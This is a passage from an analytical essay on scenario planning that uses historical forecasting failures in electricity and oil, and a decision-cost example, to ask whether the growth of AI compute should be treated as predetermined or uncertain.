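P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A border that looks settled because it has only a 1% chance of changing in any one year has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of changing at least once in 25 years. That is about the share of Tetlock's cases that changed. For the same reason, it is a mistake for a planner to expect a treaty or law to survive the whole horizon just because it will almost certainly survive next year.

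### What "almost certain" is worth

Wack's definition includes events that "almost certainly will occur", and officials use the same words when they assess threats. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested how reliable such judgements are by asking 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. The officials made 63,130 judgements.

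Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. When officials gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each numerical answer by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and 68% of the officials did worse. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

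Most of the questions were about present facts, but the officials were even more overconfident on those about the future. They answered quickly in a survey, so the results measure intuition rather than careful analysis. Scenario workshops also rely on quick judgements when a team sorts a long list of driving forces in an afternoon.

A short warning can reduce the bias. Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a short text on how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent about two minutes on it and scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution.

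He also tested whether wording affected the answers. For 280 questions, he asked some officials for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that the opposite was true. The two averages should have added up to 100% but came to 110%, because people tend to believe whatever statement they are asked about. A scenario team can run the same check by asking half its members for the chance that a supposed certainty will hold until the horizon and the other half for the chance that it will fail. If the two averages add up to much more than 100%, part of the team's confidence comes from the wording of the question.

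## What it costs to put an element on the wrong side

Even careful planners sometimes misclassify an element, and the consequences depend on the direction of the mistake. Planners who treat an uncertain outcome as predetermined commit money to a future that may never arrive, and this error is easy to document because it leaves abandoned plants and unpaid debts. Those who make the opposite mistake, treating a predetermined outcome as uncertain, keep hedging or waiting when they should be preparing. They mostly lose time, which leaves fewer records.

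### Electricity demand in the United States

For most of the period after the Second World War, Americans used about 7% more electricity each year while its price fell. *National Energy Outlook* (1976), a US government review, shows annual growth of 5.4% to 9.0% from 1960 to 1973. According to the review, "growth was deemed inevitable" in the electricity industry. Utilities also had to commit to new power stations early, because by the mid-1970s a large one took about ten years to plan and build.

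In 1974 electricity consumption fell by 0.1%. That was more than six standard deviations below the average growth rate of the previous fourteen years, so nobody could have foreseen it from the growth record alone. But demand had grown while electricity was getting cheaper, and in about 1970 the inflation-adjusted cost of new generating capacity stopped falling and began to rise. A planner who asked why demand kept growing would have had reason, even before the 1973 oil embargo, to doubt that the growth would continue.

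The industry's forecasters changed their minds slowly. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities set up after blackouts in 1965, has published demand projections every year since 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that these projections were too high and that the council lowered its growth rate each year. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan, each less steep than the last. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from a US government energy laboratory, gives the utilities' ten-year growth forecasts as 5.7% a year in 1977, 4.0% in 1980 and 2.2% in 1985.

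In the late 1970s, some utility forecasters expected demand to grow about 6% a year over the next decade, but it grew at about half that rate. Over ten years, 6% annual growth raises demand by 79%, while 3% raises it by 34%. A utility that built for the higher figure would have had a third more capacity than it needed.

The forecasters then lowered their expected growth rate, but growth was no more certain than before, and they erred in the other direction. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* compares the council's forecasts of peak demand since 1983 with later figures, and every forecast that could be checked was too low. The council eventually conceded that it had substantially underestimated demand, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*.

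American utilities ordered power stations for growth in demand that did not come. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 100 nuclear units that they had cancelled by the end of 1982, which made up 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on these units. Between 1966 and 1972, regional forecasts generally assumed that peak demand would grow by about 7% a year or more, which would require doubling generating capacity within ten years. The forecasts for 1982 to 1991 ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% a year.

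The belief in steady growth accounts for only part of the $10 billion. Utilities gave lower expected demand as a reason for about half of the cancellations, usually along with others, such as trouble raising money or changes in safety rules. The Energy Information Administration also thought that many of the cancelled plants could still have paid for themselves by replacing electricity from oil and gas, so a utility could have been right to build even if it had overestimated growth.

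### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The best-documented loss was in the Pacific Northwest, where the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, set out in the 1970s to build five nuclear plants. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the dams on the Columbia River, supported the programme and warned of shortages by the mid-1980s.

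These warnings relied on forecasts that demand in the region would grow by nearly 5% a year far into the future. A history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's energy planning body, describes how a committee of utilities produced them. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities that had no experts of their own. The utilities passed these on to the committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. The total was partly based on Bonneville's own forecasts, so the apparent agreement across the region was weak evidence.

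Forecasters also used a crude method, extending the growth of the last two or three years in a straight line. They assumed electricity was so cheap in the Northwest that customers would not use less if prices rose. Their forecasts were too high by 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, or the output of half to one and a half nuclear plants.

In July 1976, 88 public utilities signed contracts to finance Plants 4 and 5, at an estimated cost of $2.37 billion. The contracts obliged them to pay even if the plants were never finished or the power was never needed. A month later the agency raised its estimate by $540 million. Its estimate for all five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Bonneville, which was paying for most of the first three, raised its rates more than sixfold between December 1979 and November 1983. By 1981 electricity use in the region was falling. The higher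 rates gave customers a reason to use less electricity, which reduced the demand the plants were meant to meet.

The agency abandoned Plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts, and in August the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder* called it by far the largest municipal bond default in American history. Brachtenbach, who wrote the court's opinion, said repayment with interest would have cost about $7.2 billion. The agency completed only one of the five plants, and Bonneville's debt for the first three runs until 2044. According to Financial History (2022), the region was not going to need the other four for at least fifteen years.

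The demand forecast was only one cause. Builders worked from unfinished designs and had to redo their work, and by 1981 the agency was spending 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for Plants 4 and 5 on interest. The court ruling then turned a heavy loss into a default. If demand had grown as expected, the utilities would have had more customers to share the cost and less reason to go to court, but the five plants would still have cost almost five times the 1975 estimate.

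One large customer decided differently at the time, which suggests that the forecasting error could have been recognized before the default. Seattle's municipal utility had joined a preliminary agreement for a tenth of Plants 4 and 5, which did not yet commit the city to pay for them. An environmental group sued the city and dropped the case in return for an independent study of future demand. The study, *Energy 1990*, appeared in January 1976. It treated demand as dependent on prices and on how much the city did to save energy, and concluded that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive. In July, the same month that the 88 utilities signed, the city council refused to take part.

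Bonneville had similar evidence. That summer a consulting firm told it that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating the same amount with nuclear power. Bonneville withheld the study until October, after the utilities had signed.

### Oil demand and prices after 1978

Forecasters can make the same mistake even when they give a range. Wack reproduces a 1978 forecast of world oil demand by a major oil company, which he does not name but describes as respected for its work on the future and as spending more on it than most. The range was meant to allow for surprises, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Demand fell by about 10% between 1979 and 1983 and then grew only slightly, according to *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986). Wack chose this forecast to illustrate a failure, so it is not evidence of how often such ranges miss.

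Expectations about the price were just as firm. After oil doubled in price in 1979–80, one analyst wrote that the only certainty was that real prices, meaning prices after inflation, would not be allowed to fall again. In 1980–81 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University compared ten leading models of the oil market under twelve scenarios, which varied assumptions such as economic growth, oil resources and the cost of other fuels. No model gave a lower price in 2000 than in 1980 in any scenario. The forum concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast real prices would rise over the next several decades, rather than whether they would.

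By mid-1986 oil cost about $12 a barrel, which after inflation was close to the price just before the 1973 embargo. Gately found that nearly all the models had underestimated both the fall in demand for OPEC's oil and the growth of production elsewhere. Output outside OPEC was 15% higher in 1985 than in 1980. Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, also attributes most of the error up to 1986 to assumptions about economic growth and supply outside OPEC.

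The final collapse in oil prices came in early 1986, when Saudi Arabia and its neighbours decided to raise production and let the price fall. For years Saudi Arabia had cut its own output to support the price while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas. It had both a motive and the means to end high prices, so a planner who asked who could stop the trend would have kept high prices among the uncertainties. The case for high prices had also depended on the time horizon. In the early 1970s Shell's planners had argued that no alternative fuel could arrive before the 1980s, and by 1980 that delay was ending.

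In 1986, Gately thought nobody should dismiss the high oil prices that models projected for 2000. In a typical scenario, the projections ranged from $40 to $80 a barrel in 1981 dollars. Oil cost about $28 a barrel in 2000, or roughly $15 in 1981 dollars.

Nobody seems to have calculated what the belief in rising prices cost oil companies. According to *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article, other oil companies built up stocks in 1981, after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. strategy+business adds that Shell's planners were by then telling managers that OPEC would fragment. Both accounts flatter Shell and neither gives a figure, but a company that stocked up at peak prices must have lost money on the oil.

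### Why a scenario set can hide the mistake

None of the 120 combinations of ten models and twelve scenarios had oil cheaper in 2000 than in 1980. Three of the models did show prices falling in the early 1980s, but by less than half as much as they actually fell. An oil company could have tested an investment against all 120 combinations without learning what would happen if oil was cheaper in 2000. Adding more scenarios would not have helped unless one of them changed the shared assumption, which was also true of the scenarios that NASA's leaders wrote in 2006.

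In another example Gately describes, from December 1985, William Hogan and Paul Leiby projected oil prices under many combinations of assumptions about demand, exchange rates and OPEC's capacity. Their lowest prices for 1987 were not much below those of 1985. They had not included a complete collapse of OPEC or a large, sudden increase in output. Within about six months, an increase in output had cut the price by more than half.

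It is easier to catch a settled element wrongly treated as open than an open one wrongly treated as settled. The first appears in the scenarios with at least two outcomes, so someone can ask whether each is still possible. Shell's team did this when it dropped its family of scenarios with plentiful oil. An element treated as settled is the same in every scenario, so planners have less reason to question it, particularly if they have not written it down.

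Lang and Ramírez (2024), in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, call such a set of unexamined assumptions about the future a "ghost scenario". They argue that every strategy contains one, usually made up of a few trends that leaders expect to continue. They compare it to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or two faces, but never both at once, because executives who concentrate on their plan lose sight of the assumptions it depends on.

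The main example is the British railway network. In July 2022 Britain recorded temperatures above 40°C for the first time. Rails bent in the heat, and operators cancelled many trains and slowed others to 60 miles an hour. Engineers had designed the track on the assumption that the climate would stay as it had been. Probably no one had listed this assumption as a prediction, because it was part of the design standard.

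Writing scenarios does not automatically remove the problem. Writing for McKinsey, Charles Roxburgh describes an investment bank whose worst case in 2001 was a 5% fall in revenue, which proved far too mild. He warns that a team with four scenarios in a grid may convince itself that only four outcomes are possible, and suggests listing the extreme events of the past 30 or 40 years and checking whether the scenarios include anything comparable. In 1980 such a list would have included several sharp rises in the oil price but no collapse on the scale of 1986, so the check works only for surprises that have a precedent.

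Lang and Ramírez recommend writing out the ghost scenario and comparing it with a few alternatives. In 2021 Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, did this with digital currencies. The number of cryptocurrencies had more than doubled that year, to over 9,000. Swift's executives explored scenarios in which people stopped trusting the technology or the companies behind it, instead of assuming that the growth would continue. Lang and Ramírez say this protected Swift from hype, but they worked on the exercise themselves and do not compare Swift's later decisions with those of similar organisations.

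A quicker check is to estimate what the plan would lose if each constant, in turn, proved wrong. Shell's planners did this for the element they were surest of, the coming oil crisis, by writing "phantom scenarios" that delayed it by five and fifteen years.

### The internet company that ignored "Gruel"

Good examples of the opposite mistake are harder to find. The writer Art Kleiner describes one from his own work in his strategy+business profile of Wack. At the height of the dot-com boom, he ran a scenario project for an internet service provider. In three of the group's four scenarios, the company succeeded easily. In the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped putting venture capital into internet businesses. Kleiner tried to make the group take Gruel more seriously but failed. Preparing for it would have meant spending less, building up cash and looking for short-term revenue. The venture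 funding did stop, and the company no longer exists.

Kleiner later wrote that he should have told his clients that Gruel was predetermined, not just plausible. But he wrote this in 2003, after the crash, and cites no evidence from the time of the project that would have established it. The boom arguably had to end, since companies that spend more than they earn constantly need new money and investors have a limited supply. But that argument doesn't show when it would end, so over the year or two that mattered to the company, the end of easy money was still a critical uncertainty.

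The company also did not need certainty to act. Suppose that keeping a cash reserve would have cost $1 million in lost growth but saved a $20 million business if funding stopped. The reserve would have been worth keeping if the probability of that was above 5%. The group included Gruel in its set of scenarios but gave it almost no weight, so it did not really treat the outcome as open. Kleiner also says that his clients helped make Gruel happen by not seeing it. One small company could not stop the supply of venture capital, but it could leave itself unable to survive if the supply stopped.

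The mortgage resets of 2008 are a clearer example of a settled event that companies overlooked, although Roxburgh also pointed them out only afterwards. Clear cases are probably scarce because hedging against something bound to happen rarely ruins an organisation. The organisation pays for the hedge and starts late, but when it does fail, there are usually other explanations.

### How sure a planner needs to be

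In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Cynthia Selin gives the example of a utility planning for the electricity AI may use. The utility may build too little capacity if it assumes that more efficient chips will hold down demand, or too much if it assumes that AI's demand is nearly unlimited. Selin asks which assumption the utility should treat as fixed and which it should leave open, but does not work out an answer.

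In this invented example, which leaves aside how much power AI will really need, a utility has three choices. All amounts are in hundreds of millions of dollars. The utility can build a power station now and lose 3 if the demand does not come. It can wait and lose 5 if the demand comes and it has no power to sell. Or it can buy an option by paying 0.4 now for a site and a grid connection, then lose another 1.5 if the demand comes, because it has to build in a hurry and opens late.

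If p is the probability that the demand comes, the expected losses are:

build now = 3 × (1 − p)

buy the option = 0.4 + 1.5 × p

wait = 5 × p

| Choice | Loss if demand comes | Loss if it does not | Expected loss at p = 0.9 | Expected loss at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| Buy the option | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Wait | 5 | 0 | 4.50 | 1.50 |

The utility treats the demand as settled if it builds now and as open if it buys the option. Building has the lowest expected loss when p is above about 0.58, buying the option when p is between about 0.11 and 0.58, and waiting when p is below about 0.11.

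The table also shows that, with these numbers, the two mistakes are about equally expensive. If p is 0.9 and the utility buys the option, it treats a nearly settled outcome as open, and its expected loss is 1.45 higher than if it had built. If p is 0.3 and it builds, it treats an open outcome as settled, and its expected loss is 1.25 higher than if it had bought the option.

If the demand has a probability of 0.6, the utility should build the plant, even though the demand isn't predetermined. It can act as if the demand were certain and still keep a scenario in which the demand never comes, so that it has a plan for selling or delaying the plant.

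The threshold of 0.58 depends entirely on the losses. If L is the loss on an unneeded plant, building beats the option when p exceeds (L − 0.4) ÷ (L + 1.5).

| Loss if the plant is not needed | Build if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (another utility will buy most of it) | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.86 |
| 30 (the debt could bankrupt the utility) | 0.94 |

A utility that can resell a plant needs much less confidence in future demand than one that cannot. The 88 utilities that signed for Plants 4 and 5 should have demanded very strong evidence of that demand, because they had promised to pay for plants that might never produce power and that nobody else wanted half-built. A straight-line projection from two or three years of growth was not strong enough evidence.

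Overconfidence matters more when an unneeded plant would cost more. Suppose an expert says the demand is certain, but its true probability is 0.73, as it would be if the expert were as unreliable as those in Tetlock's study. If an unneeded plant would cost the utility 3, it should still build, so the expert's overconfidence does no harm. If the plant would cost it 12, building has an expected loss of 3.24, compared with 1.50 for the option.

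Delay can move the threshold the other way. Brattle's *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (2024) describes how forecasters traditionally weigh the probability of forecasting too high or too low against the cost of each. It argues that forecasting too low has become more expensive, because new power stations now wait a long time for a grid connection and transmission lines take longer to build. In the invented example, if these delays raise the later cost of the option from 1.5 to 4, the option is never the best choice. The utility should then build if p is above 0.375 and wait if it is lower.

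A planner who wants to know what it would cost to be wrong about a supposed certainty has to calculate the loss for a world in which that certainty has already failed. Wack recalls that in the oil business, one or two years of normal market growth used to make up for any investment made too early. The same was true of electricity. In the mid-1970s, American utilities had a reserve of generating capacity nearly 14 percentage points above the normal 20%, so they had about 12% more capacity than they needed. If they had added no more, demand growing by 7% a year would have absorbed the excess in less than two years, but at 2% a year it would have taken more than five. The utilities' belief in growth therefore also made overbuilding look cheap to correct.

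## Whether the growth of AI compute is predetermined

A utility that builds a power station for data centres is betting that compute will keep growing, which many forecasters treat as close to certain. "Compute" can mean installed compute, the hardware that can train or run AI systems, or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Both have grown very fast, but they depend on different decisions, so a planner has to classify them separately.

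Forecasters measure installed compute in H100-equivalents or gigawatts. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that AI developers widely used in 2024. Gigawatts measure the electrical power that the chips, or the data centres around them, can draw. Newer chips do more work per watt, so installed compute grows faster in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts.

### The case for continued growth

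The fullest case is *AI in 2030*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote for Google DeepMind and published in September 2025. The training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ operations to train, a thousand times as many as the largest of 2025. Epoch AI expected installed compute to grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year.

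Epoch AI assumed that past growth would continue unless something clearly prevented it, then looked for obstacles. Developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030, but they can also train on images, video, or model-generated text. The largest training run would need about 10 gigawatts, more than nearly any power plant produces, but a developer could spread it over several sites. The hardware would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI thought developers could overcome the technical obstacles and called investment the largest uncertainty.

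A fifteen-year record of growth is the kind of evidence Kahn and Wiener relied on, but processor clock speeds had also risen for about fifteen years before they stalled. The argument about the next few years is stronger because it starts from what companies had already done. They had built clusters of more than 100,000 H100s and were building larger ones, so Epoch AI described the clusters due by 2028 as already "priced in".

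Dean (2025) reached a similar growth rate in *Compute Forecast* by studying the supply of chips. The forecast accompanies the scenario AI 2027, but its supply figures do not depend on the story. Dean expected that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which together give growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Installed compute would rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

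The forecast has done well so far, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean estimated that the world had 8.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected 18 million a year later. The actual figure was more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies that it began the year at about 5 million. Dean's starting estimate was too high and he expected too little growth, although some of the gap may come from differences in which chips each forecaster counts. If yearly sales grow 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, the stock will reach about 40 million and then about 100 million, as he forecast.

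### How far the forecasts agree

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on this work but lowers the figures for later years. It cites an estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, but forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. Annual growth would slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI hardware from 2026 onwards, and the forecast growth would require most of that.

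This twelvefold increase is in gigawatts, so it is not comparable with Dean's forecast of a tenfold increase in H100-equivalents. By his figures, the power needed for one H100-equivalent falls by about a fifth each year. If it kept falling at that rate for five years, twelve times the power would support about 36 times the computing.

The forecasts agree that compute will grow but differ greatly on how much. Epoch AI expected AI to use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, an average of about 36 gigawatts, or 2.4% (about 73 gigawatts) if its consumption doubled every year. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's projection that all data centres, including those not used for AI, will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 gigawatts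 of capacity a year later, which would draw 185 gigawatts even at half load.

Forecasters also disagree about the present. Europe 2031 gives 30 gigawatts for the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure for the same date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives just over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, excluding the power that servers and buildings add. A utility could rely on any of these forecasts to judge whether AI will use more electricity in 2030, but not to decide the size of a power station.

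### What companies have already ordered

Chip output is the easiest part of compute growth to predict a year ahead. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. Dean puts the whole world's production in 2023 at about the same amount.

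Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip output in 2025. Advanced packaging is the process that joins processors to that memory. New production lines take time to install, so the lines a manufacturer has already built or ordered limit what it can sell over the next year or so. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which does most of this packaging, had announced plans to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected that capacity to double every year but thought that harder manufacturing would offset part of the gain. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so customers will probably buy whatever the factories make.

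Data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 assumes that if European governments had decided in 2026 to host more compute, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031. This suggests that many of the largest data centres due to open by 2028 are already under construction or at least have a site. Estimates of later capacity rely much more on announced projects. Europe 2031 forecasts that the capacity of Europe's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but warns that companies may never build some of the projects they have announced.

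Power equipment is slow to arrive too. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a memo for an investment firm, reports a wait of more than 160 weeks for an electrical transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and a building. A developer who orders one in December 2026 will not receive it until 2030. Orders already placed therefore largely determine how many new transformers reach companies' sites before 2030.

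Developers can get around this limit, however. Epoch AI mentions solar panels with batteries and off-grid gas plants, and Europe 2031 mentions old industrial sites that already have large grid connections. So the wait for transformers limits new grid connections more than it limits compute.

Spending on AI compute is only partly committed. Galileo Research puts capital spending by four large technology companies at about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nvidia's chief executive projects more than $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 to 2027, as Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Sees Compute Revenue Exploding to $1 Trillion in Just Two Years*. Budgets and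 sales projections don't bind buyers the way signed orders and long-term rental contracts do. Even a signed order can be cancelled, as happened with some American nuclear plants.

### How quickly growth could slow

AI hardware has much less inertia than a town's stock of homes. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. The total in use cannot fall quickly unless owners switch chips off, but its growth can slow within a year.

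The table shows how much this matters. It starts from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, of which customers bought 25 million that year, and leaves out chips that owners retire. In the second row, growth slows because factories run short of silicon wafers. Dean expected this to cut growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With better chips, the computing power sold would still grow 1.7-fold a year.

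| Yearly sales after 2026 | Installed at end of 2027 (millions) | Installed at end of 2030 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold every year | 102 | 1,630 |
| Grow 2.5-fold in 2027, then 1.7-fold a year | 102 | 690 |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 65 | 140 |
| Fall by nine-tenths and stay there | 43 | 50 |

In every row, the world has more AI compute in 2030 than in 2026, so growth is close to predetermined. But this is a weak claim, because the 2030 totals differ by a factor of more than ten even without the last row.

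### What could break the trend

Much of the growth comes from rising spending. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued for four years, companies would buy about 200 times as much compute. If spending stayed flat, better hardware would increase the amount fivefold.

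Spending probably cannot grow at its present rate for long. If the capital spending that Galileo Research counts kept rising by 77% a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual American output. Epoch AI cites an economic model in which even larger investments make sense if a big enough training run can automate all work. Its report also found that the revenues of leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year. But spending will keep growing only as long as AI earns enough to justify it, or investors believe that it will. Planners cannot infer from the chips companies have ordered in 2026 whether investors will still believe this in 2030.

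Power shortages are more likely to affect particular places than the whole world. Chen and colleagues compared projected data-centre demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. Fewer than ten regions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the demand from the six companies they studied. Data centres could absorb almost half of local generation in Ireland, but less than a tenth in Texas and Japan. A developer that cannot get power in Ireland may be able to build in Texas after some delay.

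Local opposition has a similar effect. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. A restriction in one county may only send the developer to another, but if most good sites became unavailable, national growth would slow. That would matter worldwide, because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Restrictions on new construction would mostly affect capacity due towards the end of the decade, since they come too late to stop many buildings already under construction.

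A conflict around Taiwan would act much faster. TSMC has about 90% of its market, by Dean's estimate, and most of its advanced factories are on the island. A war or blockade could lead to something like the outcome in the last row of the table. Nobody can predict when one would happen, so planners can treat it as a wild card. Any claim that chip output is predetermined then depends on Taiwan continuing to export.

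Export controls have so far affected who gets AI chips more than how many the world makes. Factories are working close to full capacity, and chips that Chinese companies are barred from buying can go to buyers elsewhere. Dean expected China's four largest technology companies to lose only a little of their share because smuggling continued and enforcement was poor. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Access to foreign chips is a critical uncertainty for a Chinese developer even over one year, since a government can change the rules by decree. This uncertainty matters much less for the world total unless controls also stop Chinese factories from getting the machines they need.

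### Why training compute can part from installed compute

A developer with a large stock of chips can choose how much of it to use for one model. The total for a training run is:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Dean assumes that developers achieve 40% of a chip's speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used all of them on one model, it would have reached 10²⁶ operations in less than two days.

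Developers use their chips for more than training runs. Large AI companies were using 60% to 80% of their compute to serve users and run finished models, according to Epoch AI's 2025 report. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from infrastructure for running models to overtake revenue from training infrastructure in 2027. Developers also need chips for experiments and generating training data. Dean expected these two uses to take more than half of the leading company's compute by the end of 2027, and training runs to take about a fifth. Installed compute could therefore double while the largest training run stayed the same size.

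Training compute can also grow faster than installed compute for a while, if developers give each run a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way, and concluded that there was room for growth. But if training compute grows fourfold a year and installed compute grows 2.3-fold, one run would occupy about 40% of the world's AI chips after five years. If training compute grows fivefold, one run would need about 120%, which is impossible. The upper end of the projection is therefore possible only if training runs last longer, which Epoch AI thought unlikely, or if installed compute grows faster than it projected. Installed compute grew faster in 2025, but it may not triple every year.

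### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Public estimates of their training compute, which outsiders can rarely check against a developer's own figures, had typically been too high. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities.

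The trend line in *AI in 2030* passes through about 10²⁶ operations in 2025 and would reach four or five times that in 2026. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were therefore well below the line, which weakens the assumption that a developer must follow it to stay at the frontier. This does not refute the trend, because the line describes the largest models. Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, and Anthropic's largest may have used far more compute.

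This is possible because algorithmic efficiency improves. As methods get better, developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues (2025) put the gains at about sixfold a year, while earlier studies found about threefold, as Genewein and colleagues report. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁷ operations with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ two years later.

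Efficiency gains and larger training runs can also substitute for each other. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines more hardware with better methods, grows about tenfold a year. To reach that rate, the number of operations must grow by a factor of 1.7 if better methods contribute a factor of six, or by 3.3 if they contribute a factor of three. A forecaster therefore cannot work out how fast training compute is growing just from how fast models are improving.

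Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, weakens the connection further. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model after the first stage, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities while o3 scored 149, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Reinforcement learning also uses compute, which Anthropic's figures include, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

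In 2025 Epoch AI said a breakthrough in training efficiency could change the growth trend in AI compute, but did not include one in its default projection. The invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had not disrupted that trend, so the group thought a disruption in the next five years was unlikely. Developers had usually used any savings to train larger models. They may do so again, and Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in 2026.

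Better methods may also depend on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of the sixfold yearly gain might therefore disappear if training compute levelled off, which is a reason for compute forecasts not to assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale matters little for his own question of whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware.

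### What this does to a trend line built on outside estimates

An error in the estimates does little harm if it is always by the same factor. If every estimate is four times too high, the true trend still grows at the estimated rate, and at growth of 4.5-fold a year each milestone arrives about 11 months later than forecast.

The forecast is further off if the error in the estimates has grown over time. This is plausible, because developers once published many details of their training runs and now usually keep them secret. Suppose the estimates for 2020 were right and those for 2026 are four times too high. Compute would then have grown about 3.6-fold a year, not 4.5-fold. An extrapolation to 2030 would be ten times too high, because it starts four times too high and then rises too steeply. The largest model would use 10²⁸ operations instead of 10²⁹.

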